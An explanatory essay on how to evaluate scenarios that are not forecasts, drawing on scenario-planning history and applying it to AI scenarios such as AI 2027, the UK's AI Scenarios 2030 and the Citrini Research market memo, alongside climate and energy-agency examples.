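# How to judge AI scenarios that are not forecasts, before and after the fact

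## Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future, usually with the events and causes that lead to it. Military analysts in the United States began writing scenarios in the 1950s. Oil companies, government departments and environmental agencies later adopted the practice, mostly to prepare for conditions they could not control or predict. Since 2025, some of the most widely read writing about artificial intelligence (AI) has also taken this form. These scenarios are set a few years ahead and describe AI systems outdoing human researchers or replacing office workers, or governments agreeing to slow the technology down. Several of the writers insist they are not making predictions. If so, readers cannot judge their scenarios just by waiting to see what happens, and need another way to tell good ones from bad.

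A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast, and a year of such forecasts is easy to grade, because it should have rained on about 70% of the days given that figure. A scenario strings many events together and gives reasons why one leads to the next, which makes it harder to assign a probability. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a review of more than two dozen techniques, describes probability trees, which link scenarios to forecasts. Each uncertain event is a fork, each branch has a probability, and the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it. Even the most likely path can therefore be unlikely, a point reportedly made by Herman Kahn, the American strategist who wrote the first scenarios. For example, if a story passes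 ten forks and takes the likelier branch, at 80%, every time, it is the most probable path through the tree, but its chance of coming true in full is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

### What counts as a scenario

Specialists complained for decades that nobody agreed on what "scenario" meant. To check this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched a library of works on scenario planning, going back to 1967, for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and sorted the most common words in those definitions under six headings. In their synthesis, a scenario concerns the future (100 occurrences) and outside conditions that its users do not control (70). It should be possible, plausible and internally consistent (70), and it takes the form of a story or description (59). It also belongs to a set (57) whose members differ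 in some way that matters (23).

Word counts are limited evidence here, because they show how often scholars use a term, not how firmly they would insist on it, and most of the 77 definitions come from the tradition that grew up around Shell. For AI, this matters most for the requirement that scenarios come in sets. Spaniol and Rowland turned their six headings into a series of yes-or-no questions for separating scenarios from other things, and a single story about AI fails the fifth. Bishop and colleagues had found the same confusion of definitions but did not insist on a narrow one. They counted as a scenario any account of a possible future state, or of how that state might come about, whether or not it belongs to a set. The broad usage suits AI better, since some of the best-known AI scenarios stand alone. A scenario set is then a group of scenarios designed to be used together, and a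 critical uncertainty is an important, hard-to-predict factor on which the scenarios in the set differ.

### From RAND to Shell

Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the American military, from 1948 to 1961. In the late 1950s, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), RAND's researchers used the word "scenario" for the states of the world in which a weapons system or a strategy would have to perform. The term came from theatre and then film. By one account, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to "causal processes and points of decision". Their definition does not mention accuracy.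 Kahn also made forecasts, and once claimed to have found the fifteen trends that drive most of human history.

Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at Royal Dutch Shell between 1971 and 1982, and the company's handling of the 1973 oil shock later made the method famous. Wack wanted managers to question their picture of how the world worked, and judged a scenario by whether they did. Peter Schwartz's bestseller *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and the consultancy Global Business Network then spread Shell's approach so widely that many practitioners came to think it was the only one.

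*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) traces the field's history and sorts its methods into three schools. Shell's approach belongs to the school of intuitive logics, in which a group discusses the forces at work and writes several stories that it finds plausible, generally without probabilities. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel began the French school, La Prospective, and Michel Godet continued it. It centres on the preferred future, the one that an organisation or country would choose and might bring about.

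The third school, founded by Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon, is called probabilistic modified trends and aims to identify which futures are probable. One of its techniques, trend impact analysis, starts from an existing trend and a possible event that would disturb it. The analyst estimates how soon the event would begin to change the trend, when the effect would peak and settle, and how large it would be, then redraws the trend. In the other technique, cross-impact analysis, experts give each event on a list a probability, then estimate how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. A computer uses random numbers to decide which events occur, adjusts the remaining probabilities to match, and repeats the run many times to count how often each event occurs.

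Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, labels the three schools by plausibility, preference and probability. The labels are tidier than the practice. Godet, of the "preference" school, wrote a program that ranks scenarios by probability and repairs the experts' figures when they contradict one another. The rule it enforces is elementary:

P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y) + P(x | not y) · P(not y)

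An expert who gives an event a 50% chance overall, but 20% if some other event happens and 30% if it does not, has given inconsistent probabilities, because the overall chance must lie between 20% and 30%.

### Two uncertainties, four stories

The European Environment Agency found that most practitioners use the two-axis method, which came out of Shell and the Global Business Network. *The Futures Toolkit*, a UK Government Office for Science manual for officials, contains a version that a dozen people can work through in four or five hours. The group lists the things that drive change in its field and keeps those it judges both important and highly uncertain, ideally ten or more. It names two opposite outcomes for each of these critical uncertainties, such as high and steady productivity growth versus low and fluctuating productivity. It then groups the pairs into two clusters that should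 be independent of each other, and picks or composes one overarching axis from each.

Crossing the two axes gives four quadrants, each the basis for one scenario. Participants describe what work, politics, travel or shopping would be like in each. They name each scenario, taking care not to give the attractive name to the future they prefer. After comparing the four, they write them up as narratives. For a project on cutting carbon emissions, the Office used economic growth and technical progress as one axis and social cohesion and trust in institutions as the other. The four scenarios were named Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society.

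The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) applies the same method to AI. Its two axes are the pace of AI progress and how many workers have the skills to use it, and its horizon is 2030.

| | Many workers ready for AI | Few workers ready for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | Supercharged Progress: productivity soars, many jobs disappear, new occupations grow fast | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, unemployment spikes |
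| **Incremental AI progress** | Co-Pilot Economy: AI mostly assists people, industries change step by step | Stalled Progress: productivity gains are patchy and concentrate in a few firms and places |

Scenarios in the same row of the grid share the same technology and differ only in the workforce, so the gap between Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement is an estimate, in story form, of what training is worth. The drawback is that everything else has to fit around two variables. The axes leave out who owns the most capable systems, whether those systems stay under control and how governments get along, so the writers must either hold these constant or improvise them. Bishop and colleagues regard the limit to two variables as the method's main weakness. The alternative is to use more uncertainties with more outcomes for each, but five uncertainties with three outcomes apiece already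 yield 3⁵, or 243, combinations.

Even two axes can be hard to interpret consistently. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt observed a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and found three contradictory interpretations of its axes among the people working on it. The project went ahead anyway, and its publications treated the axes in different ways.

### Four kinds of AI scenario

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, classify scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a chosen target. They concede that Kahn and Wiener would not have called anything predictive a scenario, but they keep the term because practitioners use it that way. For AI, it helps to separate stress scenarios from the exploratory group. A stress scenario is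 a single adverse story used to find out what would break.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the leading example of a predictive scenario. Its writers presented it as their "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI. They drew on trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises, wrote the story one period at a time to the end, then scrapped it and did it again. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and they say they are not making a recommendation. Even so, the title is easy to misread. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The story also has two endings, and they added the second to show a more hopeful outcome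 from roughly the same premises, not to improve the forecast.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an exploratory set of five futures that differ on six critical uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between states. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in Slow Burn and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in Take-Off. The Office gives no likelihoods, reasoning that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data would not settle it. It also left out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each future. This use of the set is called stress-testing, but it does not make the five futures stress scenarios.

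Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a genuine stress scenario, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in February 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as a mock "macro memo from June 2028" in which AI has displaced white-collar workers in large numbers and share prices have collapsed. In the preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the firm calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and hopes it will leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", traders' language for very bad outcomes thought to be unlikely.

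In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a normative scenario that it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the thinking: people cannot stave off the technology for good, but they can slow it down until the world is ready. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, called the scenario a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though the AI Futures Project also considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

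### Why one yardstick fails

Accuracy is the obvious test of a scenario, and it is the right one for AI 2027 because its authors asked to be judged on it. The test should still be applied to each part of the story separately, because a story with ten forks is unlikely to come true as a whole.

The same test gives silly results when applied to the British set. In 2030, AI cannot both outperform people at only a minority of cognitive tasks and outperform experts at nearly all of them, so most of the five scenarios must turn out wrong as complete descriptions, however well the Office did its work. Passing the set if any one scenario comes true does not help either, because an author could then improve the chance of passing just by adding scenarios. A set should be judged by whether it covers the futures its users need to think about.

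A stress scenario describes an event its authors think improbable, so the event's failure to happen is little evidence against the scenario. Investors or ministers may even have prevented the event by acting on what they read. Readers can better judge the scenario by asking whether each step could cause the next as described, and whether the exercise exposed a weakness that people had missed.

Normative scenarios are hard to judge by outcomes, because governments may ignore a sound plan or carry out a foolish one. John Anderson of NASA used to ask engineers to imagine a one-day mission to Jupiter, which no existing rocket could come close to making, and to work backwards to the technologies it would require. Futurists call this backcasting. Although nobody flew to Jupiter in a day, the exercise was worth doing if it turned up research that NASA could start at once. Feasibility is a fair test,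 however, of a plan that people are meant to follow. One reader commented under the announcement of *AI 2040* that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, and that it never considers that Washington might take over the AI companies.

Judging every scenario by a gentler standard than accuracy would be no better. Plausibility alone is too low a bar for a scenario that its authors call their best guess. Requiring a scenario to cover a range of futures would mean faulting AI 2027 for being one story with two endings, which is all it was meant to be.

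Work that its author does not present as a forecast can still contain forecasts. The Government Office for Science declines to predict which of its futures will occur, yet one of its findings is a plain forecast that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". The AI Futures Project recommends delaying superintelligence to 2040 and says that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. That date is a conditional forecast, and it will be much harder to check if governments do step in.

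## The disclaimer "not a prediction"

A writer who calls a scenario "not a prediction" usually means only that readers should not bet on it. Taken strictly, though, the disclaimer supports a stronger conclusion, that nothing could show the scenario to be wrong. The argument is that such a scenario assigns no probability to its events, and that events can only count against a claim that carries a probability. Without one, nobody can say whether the outcome should have been surprising. By this reasoning, a critic who compares the scenario with the news has misread it.

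Many scenarios leave out probabilities, at least for the story as a whole, but a claim can be tested without one. An engineer who says that a bridge will hold if a forty-tonne lorry crosses it has given no probability, yet she is wrong if the bridge collapses under that lorry. Similarly, "If A happens, B follows" is false if A happens and B does not. If A never happens, the claim remains untested, but that doesn't make it untestable.

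If scenarios claimed only that something could happen, the disclaimer "not a prediction" would be almost completely sound. Almost nothing that happened later could prove them wrong, because something that was possible may still not occur.

### What a scenario can still get wrong

Even without probabilities, a scenario commits its writer to claiming that events like these could happen, that each step would lead to the next, and that the chosen uncertainties are the ones that matter. A scenario set also implies that its scenarios together cover the futures its users should prepare for. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which gives no likelihoods, is a good test case.

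The Office scored each of its five futures from 1 to 5 on each critical uncertainty, and defined 1 and 5 as the bounds of the plausible outcomes for 2030. An outcome is plausible, roughly, if there are enough grounds to take it seriously. Slow Burn scores 1 on adoption, but even in that future people and businesses use AI widely, mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on what it may do unsupervised. The Office has therefore claimed that adoption in 2030 will not plausibly be lower than this. If a string of accidents and a hostile law led most businesses to give up AI by 2029, the Office would have put the lower bound in the wrong place.

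The Office could fairly reply that it had called such a collapse implausible, not impossible, and that one freak event proves little. But this reply only works if the Office thought the collapse was improbable, which is the kind of judgment it said it was not making.

A scenario's claims about cause and effect are easier to check. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It acknowledges that restricted access, law or organisational habits could break the link. If AI in 2030 outperforms experts at nearly everything and most firms still tightly restrict its use, the assumption will have failed, however likely anyone thought the scenarios were.

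Scenarios can also fail through their choice of uncertainties. Public trust is not one of the six, although the Office discusses it in several scenarios and admits that it could be among the most important influences on adoption. To build the first version of the set in 2023, the Office started from 32 combinations of extreme outcomes. It narrowed the range to 13 by removing the implausible and incoherent ones, and each removal was a small claim about what will not happen. Experts then voted for the final five.

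In its findings, the Government Office for Science forecasts that the market for the most advanced AI will remain "highly concentrated toward 2030". In Open Frontier, however, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and the scenario scores 5 out of 5 on that uncertainty. A reader who believes the finding has to regard Open Frontier as less likely than the scenarios in which a few firms dominate. The Office has therefore partly ranked its scenarios by likelihood, but it hasn't given its reasons in one place where a critic could challenge them.

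### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

If judgments of likelihood enter a scenario anyway, it may be better to state them openly. Climate researchers argued about this in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without giving any of them a probability. The panel then combined the scenarios with climate models and reported that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, a range from manageable to disastrous.

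In *What is "dangerous" climate change?*, a 2001 commentary in Nature, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to presenting scenarios without probabilities. Risk depends on how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it is, so a policymaker who knows only the range of outcomes cannot tell how much to spend on avoiding the worst ones. Schneider also thought that if the experts gave no probabilities, users would supply their own, though they knew less about the subject than the people who had built the scenarios.

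Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurement, and that nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to measure how often a given level of emissions occurs. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, and scenarios of them are "if this, then that" statements. They argued that probabilities assigned by experts would only look scientific and would hide how little anybody knew.

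Schneider was soon proved right about users. That same July, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming*, which openly gave the panel's scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. But equal weighting is a judgment, and an odd one, because the result depends on how many scenarios of each type the modellers happened to write.

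The objection that probabilities require repeated measurement seems weaker than Grübler and Nakicenovic supposed. Forecasters regularly give probabilities for one-off events such as elections, and anyone can check their record over many such events. This check is less useful for forecasts about 2100, which can't be checked in the forecasters' lifetimes. A better reason for caution is that people react to forecasts. As Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), if a high probability of disaster persuades governments to act, their action changes that probability.

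Conditional probabilities avoid much of this problem. An expert can estimate how likely an outcome is if governments adopt no new policies, and the estimate stays meaningful even if they later do. The British AI scenarios already leave out new UK policy, so the Office could add probabilities and still test policies against them. Its case against probabilities therefore has to rest on deep uncertainty alone. That argument is reasonable for a scenario as detailed as Take-Off, but much less convincing for a single question on which the Office evidently has a view, such as whether a few companies will still dominate in 2030.

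### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Users had to guess how likely the climate panel's next generation of scenarios were. Researchers built four "representative concentration pathways", each named after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap by 2100. In *The representative concentration pathways* (2011), Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues warned against treating any of the four as a forecast. They placed the highest, RCP8.5, near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy.

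Many studies of floods, crops, heat deaths and lost income nonetheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which most readers take to mean the future we will get if nothing changes. This was partly carelessness, but Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who built the pathway, had also used the phrase themselves. The pathway was also useful for research, because strong warming makes effects easier to distinguish from natural variation, and a study of what climate policy could achieve needs a world without the policy for comparison.

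In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (Nature, 2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the use of that label for RCP8.5. They pointed out that the scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, while coal was losing ground to cheaper alternatives. They thought policies then in place would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Their complaint partly repeated Schneider's, that scenario builders had said nothing about likelihood and users had mistaken a bad case for the expected one.

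Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, because total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to it. Others noted that if warming soils and forests release more carbon than models assume, concentrations could approach the RCP8.5 level with lower emissions from people. That possibility is a good reason to keep studying extreme warming, but it doesn't justify the label "business as usual", which is about what people will do.

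In its 2021 assessment the IPCC said such high emissions were unlikely, but it kept the scenario. Van Vuuren also led the scenario design for the next round of climate-model experiments, CMIP7. He and his colleagues judged that the emissions in the successor to RCP8.5 had become implausible, given the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new set instead has a scenario called High, with lower emissions than the old one.

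Events can count against a scenario even if it has no probability attached. RCP8.5 never had one, and its developers had warned against treating it as a forecast. Cheap solar panels and a faltering coal industry still undermined the claim that the world could plausibly follow it.

### The Citrini memo

Citrini Research published its stress scenario on Sunday 22 February 2026, and filled out the mock memo with invented headlines from Bloomberg and Reuters.

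The story begins in late 2025, when coding tools let a competent developer copy an ordinary business program in weeks. Corporate customers threaten to build their own software, so software companies have to cut their prices. Many of these companies charge per user, so they lose more income whenever a customer lays off staff. They respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI. In 2027, AI agents that shop on people's behalf do similar damage to middlemen such as delivery apps, estate agents and card companies. These businesses had relied on customers acting out of habit or impatience, but the agents compare every price.

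Then the losses spread. By Citrini Research's figures, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending. A product manager who used to earn $180,000 now drives for Uber on $45,000, and thousands like her push down other drivers' pay. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits and lay off more people. Citrini calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake".

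In Citrini's scenario, AI spending holds up during the slump because companies are swapping one running cost for another. A firm that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

The remaining steps are financial. Private lenders had financed buyouts of software companies on the assumption that subscriptions would keep renewing. Some of these lenders own life insurers and invest policyholders' money in the loans, so defaults affect ordinary savers. Next, $13 trillion of mortgages come into doubt, because they depend on borrowers keeping roughly the same income for up to thirty years.

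| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 share index nears 8,000; US job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New weekly unemployment claims reach 487,000; software loans start to default |
| November 2027 | Markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%; the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak; house prices in San Francisco are down 11% in a year |

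In the scenario, labour's share of national output drops from 56% in 2024 to 46% by mid-2028. The memo's imaginary writers then forecast that if the mortgage market cracks later that year, the fall in shares would rival the 57% fall of the 2008 financial crisis, putting the S&P 500 at about 3,500.

On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index lost about 800 points. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo may have played a role. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners even though the programme included reminders that it was fiction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published work of fiction may have helped cause a market dip for the first time that week. Linas's newsletter post *The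 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reported that the memo had 16 million readers on X and that shares of KKR, an investment firm named in the memo, fell 9%.

The timing suggests that the memo caused people to sell, but doesn't prove it. As Krugman also pointed out, the Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, the president had replaced them with new ones, and investors feared an attack on Iran. If people did sell because of the memo, they raised their estimate of the chance of a crash after reading a text that said it was not predicting one. That could be reasonable, since someone who had never thought about life insurers holding software loans had learned of a way to lose money and ought to give it some weight. But the vivid detail may have led them to give it too much.

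Two days after the memo was published, the trading firm Citadel Securities issued a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Part of it cites current data showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that the share of people using AI at work every day looked stable. This is weaker evidence against the memo than the rebuttal's tone implies, because the memo's scenario has white-collar job openings collapsing in late 2026 and a recession in 2027. Healthy figures for February 2026 are consistent with a crisis that had not yet started. They do count against the memo's claim that AI layoffs were already under way.

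The objections to the causal steps are better, and the disclaimer doesn't answer them. Citadel Securities proposes a brake on the loop that Citrini said had none. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than AI uses now, which would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people once the machine cost more than the employee. Flight also expects adoption to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flattening as the remaining users gain less from it.

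Flight's other main argument is about accounting. Measured output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises while consumers spend less, one of the other three must rise. That is a problem for what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't refute the whole memo. The story includes huge continuing investment in data centres, which could fill the gap for a while, and by 2027 output in the story is falling, so the other components no longer have to rise.

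Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would need much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no fiscal response, few investment opportunities and no limit on computing power. Citrini would dispute the need for near-total replacement. In its memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%, because the people who lose their jobs spend the most. The disagreement is over whether extra spending by people who gain from AI would make up for those cuts.

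Krugman thinks it would, because productivity gains lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. He could find no case of a technology causing a slump by wiping out an industry, and noted that the 1990s technology boom brought a recession only when it ended. He allows one exception, if the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by far more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence of that. The second half of the memo is about debt, and Citrini's case would be much stronger if it had shown how much of the software lending and mortgage debt was at risk, instead of describing one large default and quoting the size of the market.

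Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports some support for the memo from economic history. In Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period economists call Engels' pause. Workers can therefore miss out on the gains from new machines for decades. But the economy grew during that period, so it doesn't support the memo's crash scenario.

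Critics can also check individual causal links in a scenario. In the memo, estate agents' commissions on house purchases shrink from 2.5–3% to under 1% once AI gives buyers the same information. Loeber replies in *Contra Citrini7* that people have been predicting the end of the estate agent for twenty years. Websites already provide most of the information, yet Loeber's own agent recently made about $50,000 for some ten hours of work. Inertia and regulation have preserved the commission, and better software removes neither.

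Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from the same premise of rapid AI progress as the crisis scenario and uses the same "not a prediction" disclaimer, but ends in prosperity. Both futures may well be possible. But if the same premise leads to both, at least one of the writers has left out a condition that determines which one happens. Readers can look for that condition now, without waiting for 2028.

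### The energy agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has been publishing scenarios long enough for critics to compare them with what happened. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* has a central scenario, once called the Reference Scenario, later New Policies and now Stated Policies. The agency says none of its scenarios is a forecast. The central one shows where energy use would go under the policies that governments have adopted and, in later versions, those they have announced.

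The International Energy Agency's outlook was far too low on solar power for years. The Economist gave the figures in a 2024 essay. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency's outlook had it reaching 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023. A 2009 Greenpeace scenario of how the world ought to cut its emissions had 921 gigawatts by 2030, which was also too low but much closer.

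Later outlooks were slow to catch up. Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell (2015) found that the 2010 edition had solar reaching 180 gigawatts in 2024, a level the world reached in January 2015. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the yearly installations in successive outlooks against the real ones. Actual installations climbed steeply, but each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure and projected that they would barely change afterwards.

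The IEA replies that the scenario showed what would happen if governments went no further than their existing plans. Governments did go further, most importantly China, which began to support solar on a huge scale after 2010. A central scenario that guessed at future laws would be less useful to a minister who wants to know what today's laws will lead to. The IEA also publishes a five-year report on renewables that it does call a forecast, so readers who wanted a prediction could have used that instead.

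The reply would explain a miss in one edition, or misses in both directions. It explains a long run of misses on the same side less well, because policy was only one of the inputs. The outlooks also contained assumptions about how fast solar panels would get cheaper and how fast companies could install them, which are not policies. Policy and cost are hard to separate here, since subsidies increased production and larger production lowered prices. The agency could measure how much of the error was due to policy by rerunning its old models with the policies governments later adopted. If the results came close to the real installations, the conditional claim would stand. If they still fell far short, the models were wrong about solar power, and saying that the outlooks were not forecasts would not excuse the error.

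Many readers ignored the disclaimer. The Economist's essay, for example, treated the 2009 figure as a prediction. This is understandable when an official body publishes a central scenario every year, with figures for each fuel and decade but no probability. Investors and officials who need a number will use the central one.

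## Plausibility

Scenario writers who decline to give probabilities usually say their scenarios are plausible. Specialists treat plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for a good scenario. But Urueña (2019) pointed out in *Understanding "plausibility"* that they have not agreed on what the word means or how to check for it. A workable definition is that a scenario is plausible if there are enough grounds to take it seriously as a possibility.

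A plausible scenario must be more than possible. No law of nature prevents every office worker in France from resigning next Tuesday, so it is possible, but nobody has a reason to plan for it. Consistency is not enough either, because the parts of a story about the mass resignation could all fit together and still have nothing to support them. Desirability is also distinct from plausibility. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, see only an indirect link between the two, because people work towards futures they want and sometimes get them.

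Researchers disagree about how sharply to separate plausibility from probability. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that futurists use these three terms interchangeably and urged them to be stricter. Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, objected that whole schools of scenario planning had defined themselves by choosing plausibility over probability or the reverse. They thought planners would do better to combine the two.

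A detailed scenario can be plausible and still very improbable, simply because it is detailed. If you toss a coin twenty times and write down the results, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about one in a million, yet nothing about it is implausible. Morgan and Keith, who study energy forecasting, therefore went too far in 2008 when they said they could find no sensible meaning for "plausible" except that one scenario is more probable than another.

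Still, Morgan and Keith are right about scenarios of similar detail. Someone who calls one of those implausible generally means it is too unlikely to be worth considering. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) found that most definitions treat plausibility as a way of expressing uncertainty. They concluded that it combines how likely something seems with how good the knowledge behind that judgment is. This seems the best account available because it explains why two people can agree that an event is unlikely but disagree about whether it is plausible, if one of them thinks the evidence is too thin to justify confidence either way.

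### Testing a claim about office jobs

Wiek and colleagues wanted a test of plausibility that a critic could apply. They started from the saying that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, and reasoned that a scenario is better supported the more of it already exists somewhere. They ranked the grounds for calling a scenario plausible in six levels, from the weakest acceptable to the strongest.

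The table applies their levels to a specific version of a common claim in AI scenarios, that AI will soon displace office workers on a huge scale. In this version, AI eliminates one in ten American office jobs within two years.

| Level | Grounds | Does the claim have them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory or early signs suggest that it could happen | Yes. AI can already do many office tasks, and some companies have blamed it for layoffs |
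| 2 | It happened in the past, under different conditions | Partly. American factories lost about a third of their jobs from 2000 to 2010, but that took ten years, and imports were a large part of the cause |
| 3 | It is happening elsewhere, under different conditions | Only in single firms, not in any country |
| 4 | It is happening elsewhere, under similar conditions | No |
| 5 | It happened here before, under similar conditions | No. Earlier office machines each did a few tasks |
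| 6 | It is happening here now, so the trend only has to continue | No. Layoffs blamed on AI are far below the pace required |

The claim therefore meets the lowest level and has some support at the second. Under Wiek and colleagues' rules, a scenario is implausible if even one element falls below level 1. For a scenario about a particular place, most elements should reach level 4, and a highly plausible scenario has most of its elements at level 6.

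Rating each part of the claim separately is more informative than rating the whole claim. AI is getting better at office tasks, which is a trend, so that part reaches level 6. There are plenty of precedents for companies laying people off when they can do the same work for less. But there is almost no support for the idea that employers across the whole economy will reorganise their work around AI in two years, and most precedents suggest it would take longer. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and didn't reach half until around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings to get the benefit. A writer who wants to defend the claim should concentrate on explaining why the reorganisation would happen so quickly.

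The levels look more objective than they are. Wiek and colleagues applied them to Phoenix Overwhelmed, a scenario from their own university in which living conditions in the Arizona city have deteriorated badly by 2050. Keeler's 2014 dissertation, *Quenching Our Thirst for Future Knowledge*, includes the full appraisal. In the scenario, the city grows 3 to 5°F hotter, which reaches level 6 because it extends a trend observed since the 1970s. The city government also makes sustainability a high priority, which reaches level 4 because Denver and Austin had done so, though Phoenix had not. Every element reached at least level 4 and half reached level 6. The team judged the scenario "highly plausible", although it fell just short of their own standard, which required most elements to reach level 6. Two of the judges had also worked on the project that produced the scenario.

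Much depends on what counts as similar conditions. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives past automation as an example of a bad analogy. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines moved into new kinds of work, but an AI that can do any knowledge work, and later manual work too, could also take the jobs they would move to. If that is right, the history of factories and electric motors is a poor guide to what will happen in offices. The argument may be wrong, since it assumes AI far more general than a two-year forecast needs. The six levels can't settle the matter, because an event without precedent stays at level 1 until it starts to happen, however good the argument for it.

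A low rating can therefore mean that little is known rather than that the event is unlikely. Wiek and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the elements with the weakest support may be among the most useful to include. Their favourite example is the fall of the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak in 2011, which they call improbable but plausible beforehand because similar regimes had fallen in similar circumstances. They admit to making that judgment in hindsight, when it is much easier to find the right precedent.

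Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, used the term "plausibility squared" for a difficulty peculiar to scenarios. Readers have to judge later events within a world that earlier events created. In the Citrini memo, for instance, doubts about $13 trillion of mortgages seem natural once a tenth of the workforce is unemployed. A reader can accept each step, given the last, and never notice how different the scenario has become from the present.

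### Ten plausible steps

The rule for combining probabilities shows how far that can be. The chance that two events both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B if A has happened. The result can never be higher than the chance of A alone or of B alone. That is why a story of ten independent steps at 80% each has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. For an even chance, each step would need about 93%.

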